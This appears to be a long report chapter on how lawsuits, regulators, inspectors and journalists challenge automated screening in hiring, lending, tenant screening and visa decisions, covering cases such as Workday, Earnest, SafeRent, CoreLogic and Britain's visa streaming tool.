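Critics object that it is unfair to hold a company liable for a result it did not want and sometimes could not have foreseen. They also say the doctrine pushes employers towards quotas. A study proving that a criterion predicts good work can be slow and expensive, and a court may reject it, so it is cheaper for employers to protect themselves by selecting applicants from different groups at similar rates. Justice Antonin Scalia warned of this pressure in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, and the 2025 order contains a similar criticism.

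If the hypothetical employer kept the gap deduction and balanced its totals by adding points for a second language, it would be doing what the critics fear. Supporters reply that Title VII doesn't require employers to correct an imbalance by preferring one group, and forbids them to adjust test scores by race. Those provisions should prevent open quotas, but they do less to stop a company from quietly choosing criteria because they balance its totals.

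The critics are right about that incentive, and it is worst when companies and regulators treat the ratio as the whole test. But abolishing the doctrine would also remove the employer's main legal reason to find out whether its deduction predicts anything. The complaint about cost is also weaker for software, because rerunning old applications without a criterion costs an employer far less than testing a new exam once did.

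### How well lawsuits find harmful criteria

Lawsuits are slow. The March 2027 hearing will come nearly six years after Mobley went to the EEOC, and it will decide only whether people can sue together. Workday changed its products in the meantime by buying HiredScore. But applicants generally must file a charge within 180 or 300 days of a refusal, depending on the state, so someone who learns about a screening criterion two years later may be too late.

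Progress also depends on the plaintiffs' lawyers. In January 2026 Lin cited evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, 2026). The lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but hadn't subpoenaed any of them. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the lawyers disputed the criticism and said they were in talks with the AARP Foundation, a charity for older Americans, and others about joining the case.

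In discovery, the plaintiffs sought Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant data, but a magistrate judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026. Under Workday's contracts, each customer owns its data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the judge found that Workday didn't control it. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The evidence is therefore spread among hundreds of employers, each with its own lawyers.

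Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business use, and Workday hadn't given the data to a regulator. They advise other companies to have their lawyers direct bias tests. On this reasoning, a company may find it harder to keep its results secret in court if it uses them to improve the product or shows them to a regulator, which discourages uses that would help applicants.

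The magistrate judge held that Workday doesn't waive the privilege merely by mentioning tests of its tools outside the lawsuit. Workday told HR Dive in June that it tests the tools rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs did win access to reports on the makeup of Workday's own workforce. Workday uses the same tools in its hiring, so these reports may show whether it knew of possible disparities, but they won't show how the tools scored applicants at other companies.

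Settlements can keep evidence found in discovery from becoming public. The public knows the terms of the iTutorGroup settlement because a government agency brought the case. Private settlements are often confidential and seldom include an admission, and they can end a case before an expert's analysis becomes public. But a class settlement needs a judge's approval, so its main terms become public. If Lin breaks up the groups, Workday could settle privately with individual applicants, and the public might never learn how its tools scored those applicants.

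## Challenging loan and tenant screening

The plaintiffs suing Workday are still trying to get data on who applied and who was rejected. For US mortgages, much of that data is already public. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most lenders to report each application, the applicant's race, sex and income, and the lender's decision. Bank examiners can also inspect a lender's files. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have their models checked by people who hadn't built them. That guidance was mainly about avoiding losses, but fair-lending teams could also use the model records it produced.

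This supervision has caught disparities. By the early 1990s, the mortgage data showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants far more often than white ones, but the data omitted credit history. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, published in 1996, Munnell, Tootell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing details. Lenders there had refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. After accounting for financial differences, the researchers still found a gap of about 8 percentage points. Bank regulators later referred the lender Countrywide to the Justice Department. In 2011, Countrywide agreed to pay $335 million over claims that it had overcharged more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers or steered them into worse loans.

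Unlike many lenders, landlords don't have to report whom they reject, and no examiner routinely visits them. Federal agencies have mostly acted against false records, because credit-reporting law covers accuracy. In 2023, for example, TransUnion's tenant-screening business agreed to pay $15 million over claims that included inaccurate eviction records. The agencies are much less likely to notice when a score weighs an accurate record unfairly.

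### How credit models produce unequal results

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares a traditional model with a machine-learning model for predicting defaults on US mortgages made from 2009 to 2013. The machine-learning model was more accurate. It lowered the predicted risk for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, but for only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. It also widened the gap in interest rates between groups in a simulated market.

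Most of this happened because the new model could detect more complicated relationships between borrowers' finances and default, not because it worked out their race. Deleting proxies for race would therefore do little to narrow the gap. A lender would probably do better to compare several accurate models and choose one with a smaller disparity. The data covered only people who got mortgages, so the effect on applicants lenders refused is less certain.

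A different model helps less when the data is poor. Blattner and Nelson's 2021 paper *How Costly Is Noise?* found that widely used credit scores were roughly 5–10% less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers. The main reason was that their credit files contained less information, often because they had borrowed less before. The researchers estimated that making scores equally precise would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approval rates.

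A thin file hurts reliable borrowers because the lender has to rely more on averages. In simplified form:

predicted risk = w × risk suggested by the person's record + (1 − w) × average risk

Suppose two applicants have records that suggest a 5% risk of default, the average risk is 10%, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. The first applicant has a long record, so the model gives it a weight of 0.9 and the average a weight of 0.1. Her predicted risk is 5.5%, and she gets the loan. The second has a short record with a weight of only 0.3, so his predicted risk is 8.5% and the lender refuses him. The best remedy for him is more evidence, such as his rent payments or a small trial loan, which retraining a model on the same short record won't supply.

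Disparities in price can have a more direct remedy. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues estimated that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers paid over $450 million a year more than others who posed the same credit risk. The disparities at online lenders were similar to those at traditional lenders for one major type of mortgage and smaller for another. If risk doesn't explain the extra charge, a regulator can order refunds and limit how the lender sets prices, without asking it to lend to anyone new.

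Language models may need a different fix. In a 2024 paper on mortgage underwriting, Bowen, Price and colleagues gave several models real loan applications, changing only the stated race and the credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants, but instructing the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such penalty in newer models' loan ratings. An instruction is easy to add, but a lender would still have to test whether it works in its own system.

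### The 2026 lending rule

US lenders now have less legal reason to look for such disparities. Under a CFPB rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate impact claims. The regulation that the rule amended had recognised these claims since 1977.

In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB bases its main argument on the wording of the credit law. The Supreme Court held in a 2015 housing case that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits its purpose. The credit law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the bureau finds no mention of consequences in it. The bureau adds that fear of liability could lead lenders to consider race when they design their policies, or discourage them from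 using cheaper and newer methods. It also questions whether disparate impact liability is constitutional for some groups.

NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) replies that *Griggs*, the case that established the doctrine, interpreted similar language. It also cites 50 years of agreement among regulators, as well as Congress's intentions. A Senate report on the 1976 version of the law explicitly instructed courts to use *Griggs* as a guide. That is unusually direct evidence of what legislators wanted, but the bureau reasonably points out that they didn't put it in the law's text. The outcome may depend on how much weight judges give the report.

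Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. One industry supporter said lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. But lenders see repayment only on the loans they make (the selective labels problem), so they may never learn that they are refusing good customers.

The rule still forbids using a neutral criterion as a proxy if someone designs or applies it intending to favour or disfavour a group. It would apparently allow a model that learns a proxy without anyone intending it to. This is the biggest loss for anyone trying to hold lenders accountable for automated decisions.

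Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other home loans, and under some states' laws for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. They can also ask a court to reject the bureau's reading, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law.

On 27 May 2026 two advocacy groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two fair-lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued to overturn the rule. They claim that it is unlawful and that the bureau didn't follow the required procedures, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the question will reach the Supreme Court, where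 the conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

The plaintiffs first have to show that the rule injures them. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, points out that this is usually harder for an advocacy group than for someone who has lost money, and that the Alliance lost an earlier case over housing rules for this reason. The consultancies may find this easier, because they sell services that lenders now have less reason to buy.

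### Earnest's student loans

States can use their own laws against lenders. On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies.

Earnest launched its refinancing loans in 2015. Until 13 September 2017, its model scored applicants partly on the average rate at which people from their college defaulted on student loans, so someone who had never missed a payment could lose points for other people's defaults. The attorney general alleges that this led to worse approval rates and terms for Black and Hispanic applicants. Until 30 June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green-card holder, before considering whether they could repay.

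State investigators found these criteria by examining the company's practices, policies and internal messages. Refused borrowers would have struggled to find them on their own. When Earnest's employees recorded the reasons for a refusal, they had to choose from a menu that at times left out factors the model used, including the college default rate. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Sometimes the software produced no reason, and an employee had to work one out without knowing how the model had reached the decision.

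Earnest's policy also required staff to certify to its compliance officer that each new criterion met fair-lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate. The attorney general alleges that Earnest didn't test its models for disparate impact, and that it designed a later model at least partly to reproduce earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the college default rate could have continued to affect decisions after Earnest stopped using it as a criterion.

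Earnest must now:

- keep college default rates and college rankings out of its models, and stop automatically rejecting people without green cards
- test its models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as an update
- record each rule's thresholds, the dates it was in use and its test results
- keep records of underwriting decisions for four years, and check that refusal notices give accurate reasons
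- review its compliance, fix any problems and report to the attorney general, then send further reports for three years

The attorney general can ask for the underlying data, so Earnest can't settle every question with a favourable summary.

The case relied partly on the federal credit law, including its old disparate impact rule. A state bringing a similar case today would probably rely more on its own laws. Massachusetts also alleged that using college default rates was an unfair business practice under state law, and the 2026 rule doesn't remove that claim.

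### SafeRent and housing vouchers

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment. She had a government housing voucher that pays part of the rent and a reference from her landlord of 17 years, but her credit score was low. The management company rejected her because of a tenant-screening score from the vendor SafeRent and told her it couldn't override the result.

According to Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that represented her, SafeRent's score didn't account for the financial benefit of vouchers. Public housing authorities pay an average of more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At that average, a tenant in a $2,000-a-month apartment would owe less than $540 a month. The score used credit history, including debts unrelated to renting, so it could rate the tenant as if the whole rent were at risk. Landlords couldn't adjust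 the score to account for the voucher or for any other reason.

Louis and other applicants sued in May 2022, claiming that the score shut out voucher holders, especially Black and Hispanic ones. SafeRent replied that landlords made the final decision. The US Justice Department supported the applicants' argument that the law could apply to SafeRent, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. In July 2023 the judge let most of the case proceed, according to NCLC's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*.

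The judge approved a $2.275 million settlement on 20 November 2024. One of the two groups it covers is Black and Hispanic voucher holders in Massachusetts who were denied housing on or after 25 May 2020 because of their score, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024). The score was therefore in use at least two years before the lawsuit publicly challenged it. The court capped lawyers' fees and costs at $1.1 million, according to Jurimatic's *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al*. If the full $1.1 million comes out of the settlement, about $1.2 million is left for everyone else.

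The changes to SafeRent's conduct probably matter more. For five years, it can't give landlords a score or a recommendation to accept or decline when an applicant uses a voucher. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). If SafeRent develops a new score for voucher holders, an outside organisation such as the National Fair Housing Alliance must validate it first.

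Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score predicted how well voucher holders paid their share of the rent.

### CoreLogic and the landlord's settings

SafeRent, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, won a case about a different product, CrimSAFE, which searches for applicants' criminal records. The landlord chooses which offences count and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges.

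In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in Connecticut with her son Mikhail, who had a severe brain injury. The screening tool CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and the property manager, WinnResidential, rejected him. His mother did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge, which the authorities later withdrew. He moved in the following June, after spending about an extra year in a nursing home, according to Cohen Milstein's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*.

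Arroyo settled with WinnResidential. In April 2018 she and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, sued CoreLogic, claiming that screening by criminal record had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. CoreLogic won on that claim after a trial in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the result on 20 February 2026.

In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that housing law doesn't exempt screening vendors. But a vendor is liable only if its conduct directly causes the denial, and foreseeing the denial isn't enough. WinnResidential had chosen the search criteria, controlled which staff could see the full record and made the decision. CoreLogic had told WinnResidential in its report to check whether the record was relevant. The court also ruled that the advocacy group couldn't sue, because spending money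 to oppose a company's practices doesn't count as an injury.

The ruling is sensible where a landlord makes these choices. But WinnResidential had said it didn't know the facts behind the criminal findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. Its leasing agent saw only that a record existed, and told Arroyo that her son's application had been denied. The landlord was responsible for setting up the process that way, but a vendor that knows its customers do this has little legal reason to change its product.

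SafeRent's score is easier to connect to a denial, because the vendor decided what went into it and landlords couldn't change it. The appeals court left some room for such a case, saying that a company can be responsible for someone else's decision if the decision-maker uses no independent judgment and merely passes on the company's bias. A vendor could reduce its risk by adding more settings and telling customers to use their judgment, even if customers rarely do. The woman with the fourteen-month gap would face the same problem in suing the vendor if the employer had turned on the deduction.

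### The housing department's position

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used to help tenants bring these cases, and it supported Arroyo's side in the CoreLogic appeal. On 14 January 2026 it proposed to repeal its disparate impact rules and leave the courts to develop their own (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). The repeal was still a proposal in late April, when *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) described its likely effects. HUD has already revoked guidance and given priority to claims of intentional discrimination (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

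HUD can't abolish disparate impact claims in housing, because the Supreme Court allowed them in 2015. But HUD's rules set out what each side must prove, and the CoreLogic judges relied on them. Without those rules, a tenant might face different requirements in different parts of the country. Tenants also lose a possible investigator. That matters more for renters than for mortgage applicants, because there is no public record of rejected renters that could help start an investigation.

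### Which remedies change the screening

The Upstart, Earnest and SafeRent agreements used different remedies, none of which is enough by itself.

| Remedy | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | SafeRent paid $2.275 million | Can compensate people it shut out | Doesn't change the system |
| Ban on a score for some applicants | SafeRent can't score voucher holders for five years | Works without finding the faulty criterion | Landlords can still judge credit history themselves |
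| Ban on a criterion | Earnest can't use college default rates | Protects every future applicant | A model may learn a proxy for it |
| Outside validation | Someone must approve any new SafeRent score for voucher holders | Can catch a problem before use | Depends on the validator's standard |
| Monitor | Relman Colfax examined Upstart's model | Can search for less harmful models | Upstart could reject its advice |
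| Testing and reports | Earnest must test every year and report to the state | Can catch new problems | The lender does the testing |

The invented employer could compensate the roughly 126 people who lost places because of the gap deduction, but later applicants would keep losing places in the same way. Banning the tool from scoring anyone with a long gap would send 1,400 applications to recruiters, who might also penalise gaps. Banning the deduction would be simpler and would restore the places. The employer should still test each new version, in case the model learns to penalise gaps in some other way.

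Outside validation is a better choice when nobody knows which criterion is at fault, provided the validator sees outcomes as well as scores. The lender Earnest must keep each applicant's data, the model's prediction and the borrower's later repayment record. An auditor could use these to check the model's accuracy, but only for people who got loans.

The ban on SafeRent's score could help fill that gap for housing. Landlords will presumably accept some voucher holders they would have rejected because of the score, and those tenants' rent records could show whether rejecting them would have been a mistake. Somebody would have to collect the records before the five-year ban ends.

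## Challenging visa and asylum screening

A British employer that marked down applicants for their nationality would usually be breaking the law, because the Equality Act treats nationality as part of race. But the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, can examine visa applicants from some countries more rigorously if a minister authorises it. Immigration law everywhere makes distinctions like this, including which countries' citizens need a visa. So to win, someone who challenges a visa system over nationality has to show that it uses nationality in a way the law doesn't allow, not just that it uses it.

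Refused applicants are badly placed to challenge a decision. Most live abroad, and a person refused a British visitor visa generally has no right of appeal. They can pay to apply again or seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, but few people would hire a lawyer to contest a refusal over a two-week holiday. EU countries must allow appeals against refusals of short-stay visas, but the applicant may have to appeal in a foreign language and under an unfamiliar legal system.

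Visa authorities also have the selective labels problem, since a person refused a visa can't show that they would have gone home on time. The problem is harder still in asylum cases, because a failed claim isn't necessarily a false one and governments seldom track what happens to people they remove.

### How Britain's visa streaming tool worked

In 2015 the Home Office began using a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red, for low, medium or high risk. An official then decided each application. David Bolt, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the tool twice. The inspector can see the Home Office's internal files and interview its staff, but can only recommend changes.

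Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, gave these figures for visitor visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017:

| Rating | Applications | Approved | Refused | Decisions expected per officer per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 25 |

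A tool that judged risk well would produce the same pattern, so the approval rates don't prove that the colours influenced officers, but other evidence suggests they did. Managers concentrated their checks on decisions that went against the rating, such as approving a red application, so officers who agreed with the tool faced less scrutiny. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to defend those decisions. Bolt warned that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool", which the Home Office strongly denied.

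Officers approved nearly half of the red applications, which gave the Home Office some evidence that a red rating didn't mean automatic refusal. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, accepted this. He had watched an officer approve two linked red applications after checking the evidence. He was less sure that officers were judging green applications individually, because they approved nearly all of them.

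In the same two months, Croydon approved 72.22% of red applications to settle in Britain but only 62.5% of amber ones, which looked odd. The difference may be due to chance, since the numbers could be as small as 13 approvals out of 18 red applications and 5 out of 8 amber ones.

### How refusals led to more refusals

By 2018 the tool was a database that added up points for features such as nationality, age, travel history and reason for travel. It also used the previous year's records of immigration abuse by similar applicants. Applicants whose nationality was on a secret list automatically got a red rating, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). A country could get onto the list if its citizens had many "adverse events", which included overstaying and working illegally, but also having a visa application refused.

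Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and both groups are equally likely to obey the rules. The tool rates everyone from the first country green and everyone from the second red, and officers refuse them at Croydon's rates. The first country collects 36 refusals and the second 514. Refusals count as adverse events, so the second country now has 14 times as many as the first, which helps keep it on the list even though nobody has overstayed. The invented employer keeps its gap deduction because it has so little evidence against it, whereas the visa system also produced evidence in favour of its own ratings.

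The Home Office could have compared how often red and green visitors overstayed. Britain has recorded departures since 2015, and Croydon approved about 3,100 red visitor applications in those two months alone. The comparison would have been imperfect, because the red applicants who were approved would have been the stronger ones in their group, but officials would have learned much more from it than from a count of refusals.

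### The challenge by JCWI and Foxglove

Bolt had described the tool publicly in 2017, but many people first heard of it from a Financial Times report on 9 June 2019. Ten days later, the MP Chi Onwurah raised the story in the House of Commons and accused the government of using algorithms "in secret" (Parallel Parliament, 2019).

In *Caroline Nokes*, immigration minister Nokes (2019) replied that the tool was an "automated flowchart" that allocated applications but didn't decide them. Her examples of the factors it considered included travel history and criminal records, but not nationality. She also said the 2017 inspection had raised no concern that streaming would cause refusals, but Bolt had warned about confirmation bias, in which officers give more weight to evidence that supports the rating.

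In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). The minister had authorised closer scrutiny of some nationalities, but they argued that the tool went beyond this by influencing the decisions themselves. They also called it irrational to treat people as risky because the same system had refused others like them. This second argument was probably harder to answer, because it didn't depend on what officers were thinking.

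Before any hearing, the Home Office's lawyers said in a letter of 3 August that it would stop using the tool and leave nationality out while it redesigned the process. It also promised to carry out new equality and data protection assessments and finish the redesign by 30 October, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reported that the Home Office did not accept JCWI's allegations.

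Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* describes the case as the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The case ended the tool within about two months, but by then it had been in use for five years, and three years had passed since the inspector's first warning. No judge ruled on whether the tool was lawful, and its weights never became public. Some universities and charities had told Foxglove that they had stopped trying to bring colleagues from certain countries to Britain.

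### How nationality came back

The first replacement used four published tests: recent travel to or residence in certain countries, a trip costing no more than a tenth of the applicant's income, two years in work, and a stay of less than a month. Applications that met three of them went to a junior official, and the rest went to a more senior one. On 30 October 2021, a year after the redesign deadline, the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities.

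In *An inspection of visit visa operations*, Bolt's successor, Neal (2023), found 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to a senior official. None used nationality alone, but some came close. One covered everyone of a particular nationality who wanted a six-month visa and met one other broad condition, and it didn't tell officials what to check. The Home Office justified this profile by saying that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The roughly 94% who hadn't could still expect a longer wait.

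The new list is based on the number of asylum claims and on refusals for false information or deception, rather than on all refusals. This weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it, because officials will find more forgeries among people whose documents they check more often.

Neal concluded that, on balance, the system complied with equality law, and one manager called it "legally bulletproof". But ten of the 45 equality assessments were overdue for review, most by months, and five cited Wikipedia for their statistics. At one office, staff kept a shared notebook of unofficial profiles that had no equality assessment. The Home Office (2023) replied that it had already carried out four of Neal's five recommendations.

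The system still uses nationality, according to the Home Office's published guidance, *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023). Junior officials can grant visas but not refuse them. The lists of features that send an application straight to junior or more senior officials are blacked out. In April 2025 the department extended a version of the system to relatives of refugees, according to its *Complexity application routing solution* (2025).

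In *Visas*, the minister Malhotra (2024) told Parliament that neither the streaming tool nor its replacement used AI. If that is right, a law that covers only AI would not have applied to either.

Britain has also adopted a public rule based on nationality, known as the "visa brake". The government picks countries from which at least 100 visa holders claimed asylum in a year, if those claims equal at least 15% of the visas it issued. Wonkhe's *The visa brake judgement sheds light on Home Office decision-making* reports that officials considered narrower rules based on courses, occupations or sponsors, but thought they would be complicated to run. Because the threshold was public, opponents could argue about it when they sought judicial review. But the rule is harsher than streaming, since a blanket ban leaves an applicant no chance to prove that she is a genuine student.

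### The sham-marriage tool

The Home Office has used software since March 2015 to look for couples who may be marrying only to get round immigration rules. It added a machine-learning version in April 2019, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021). The model gives each couple a pass or a fail, and a fail can lead to an investigation. The model was trained on three years of earlier referrals, so it may flag the same kinds of couples that the officials handling those referrals suspected.

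Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for documents about the tool in November 2020 and published the results in *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* in February 2021. The Home Office's own equality assessment showed that couples of some nationalities failed more often than others. The department later disclosed two of the model's criteria, the couple's age difference and the number of trips they had taken together, but withheld the rest.

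The charity appealed to the First-tier Tribunal and lost in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner*, heard in January 2023. The commissioner, who runs the ICO and rules on information requests, had argued that the remaining criteria wouldn't help the public judge whether the tool discriminated. That seems wrong, because failure rates can show that a tool treats nationalities differently, but nobody can judge whether the difference is justified without knowing what causes it.

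Although the request for information failed, the tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", according to Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. The charity used this when it began a legal challenge to the tool itself in February 2023.

### IPIC

The marriage case made it harder to obtain the rules of Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), software that recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. According to Wilson Solicitors, a law firm, its recommendations help determine whether officials detain someone, remove them or offer them voluntary return. When someone requested the rules in October 2023, the Home Office withheld some of them. The ICO upheld the refusal in November 2024, reasoning that sorting immigration cases was much like sorting marriages (ICO, *Home Office*, 2024).

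The campaign group Privacy International spent a year on its own requests for information and received only part of what it wanted. It combined this with documents from lawyers and Public Law Project to work out how IPIC operates, according to *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected one of IPIC's recommendations but not if they accepted it. This rule gives busy officials a reason to accept the recommendations, and an applicant's lawyer would struggle to learn of it from a single case.

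On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO that IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic tags break data protection law (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). The ICO could ban the Home Office from using the tools unlawfully, according to Computer Weekly. The group's earlier complaint about GPS tagging of asylum seekers succeeded in March 2024, but the pilot scheme had already ended.

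### The Netherlands, Canada and the United States

The Dutch foreign ministry began scoring applicants for short-stay visas in 2015, based partly on their nationality, sex and age. Applicants with high scores faced more checks and longer waits. The ministry's data protection officer warned that this could be discriminatory and advised it to stop, but had no power to end the scoring, and the ministry carried on. The newspaper NRC and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports revealed the practice in an investigation published in April 2023. The ministry replied that its staff made every decision.

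Canada has been more open. It publishes an impact assessment of the machine-learning model it has used since 2018 to sort visitor visa applications from China and India, an approach it extended to other countries in 2022. The model can find a straightforward applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse anyone. A mistake by the model is therefore more likely to cause a delay than a refusal, as long as officers don't treat the lack of a quick approval as a bad sign.

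Canadian courts have given applicants little help with such software. Officers also use a program called Chinook, which displays many applications together in a spreadsheet. Much of what outsiders know about it came from an official's sworn statement in the *Ocran* case. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that Chinook had made the process unfair. The judge said that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that software influences the officer, an effect found in the experiments on human review.

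In the United States, the problem arose when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed a risk assessment tool that helped officers decide whether to detain people while their cases continued. ICE introduced the tool around 2013, adjusted it several times, and in 2017 removed its ability to recommend release. Reuters reported the change in 2018. Records obtained by civil liberties lawyers showed that ICE's New York office had released about 47% of people rated low-risk from 2013 to June 2017, but only about 3% afterwards. The lawyers sued in 2020, and a federal judge ordered the office to assess people individually. The figures from before the change made it harder for ICE to say that the tool was just finding more dangerous people.

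### What outsiders can see of Europe's systems

The European Union scheduled ETIAS, its travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, to start in the last quarter of 2026. ETIAS compares each application with risk indicators that combine features such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The law forbids indicators that rely only on age or sex, and indicators that use information revealing race or religion. If an application matches an indicator, it goes to a national official. Applicants who are refused can appeal.

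But the ETIAS law also lets officials derive the indicators partly from unusually high rates of past refusals. This could create the same feedback loop as the British tool. The system will also produce data on overstaying, which would be a much better basis for the indicators.

Outsiders such as rejected travellers, journalists and charities can't use the AI Act's register of high-risk systems to check for this, because migration systems go in a restricted section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. The entries also leave out the description of the system's data and logic, and the summary of its fundamental rights assessment. The national authority can demand more documents, but it has to know what to look for.

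The Home Office tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews, and its 2025 evaluation reported that the tool saved about 23 minutes per case. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, so the department removed them from the trial. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a summary that leaves out a threat against the claimant could still get a genuine claim refused, and claimants can't correct a summary they haven't seen.

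### The case for triage and secrecy

Governments have good reason to sort applications. Britain received more than 3.2 million visa applications in 2018, and officers who examined all of them equally closely would have less time for the suspicious ones. Sorting can also help officers find fraud. Neal reported that Croydon's checks on flagged applications uncovered 80 to 100 forgeries in one week, notably more than before the new system, but he didn't report how many honest applicants those checks delayed.

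The Home Office could test whether the sorting works by giving a random sample of low-risk applications the same checks as the flagged ones. If forgeries were nearly as common in the sample as among the flagged applications, the profiles would be of little help in finding them.

The argument for secrecy is that applicants would lie to fit the criteria. In 2020 the inspector asked the Home Office to publish an explanation of the streaming tool. The Home Office formally accepted the recommendation but then declined to release anything more about the tool's methods or data. It said that more detail would help "unscrupulous parties" manipulate the system, and that publishing the nationality list would harm relations with other countries.

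Some details should stay secret, such as the phone numbers and email addresses that officials use to recognise repeat fraudsters. The case for secrecy is much weaker for nationality, because applicants can't change their citizenship to get around the tool. Avoiding diplomatic embarrassment is a better explanation for hiding the list of nationalities, but the visa brake suggests that Britain will accept such embarrassment when it wants to. The department also published the four tests it used in 2020, but few people were travelling during the pandemic, so this is only weak evidence that publication is safe.

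Bolt replied in ICIBI's *Inspection report published* (2020) that most applicants only want to know how to apply successfully, and that secrecy increases suspicion of bias. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the types of criteria and the refusal rates by nationality, and to show the exact profiles to an inspector.

### Which checks worked

Judicial review had the clearest effect in Britain, because it was the only check that made the Home Office stop using a tool. But the charities JCWI and Foxglove would have had much less to put before a court without the inspector's work. They cited his warning about "de facto" decisions, and his figures showed how differently officers treated red and green applications.

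Inspectors raised the alarm first, about two years after the streaming tool came into use, but a minister can ignore or misdescribe what they find. Journalists made that harder in Britain, and in the Netherlands they revealed a warning that the ministry had not made public. Information requests exposed the disparity in the sham-marriage tool about six years after the Home Office first automated that work. However, neither the ICO nor the tribunal would force the department to reveal all the criteria. Data-protection complaints have been slow, though a regulator can see material that it won't make public.

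A court victory can also be temporary. The British system was using nationality again within 15 months. An inspector later found the overdue reviews and the unofficial notebook, which JCWI and Foxglove couldn't have found from outside.
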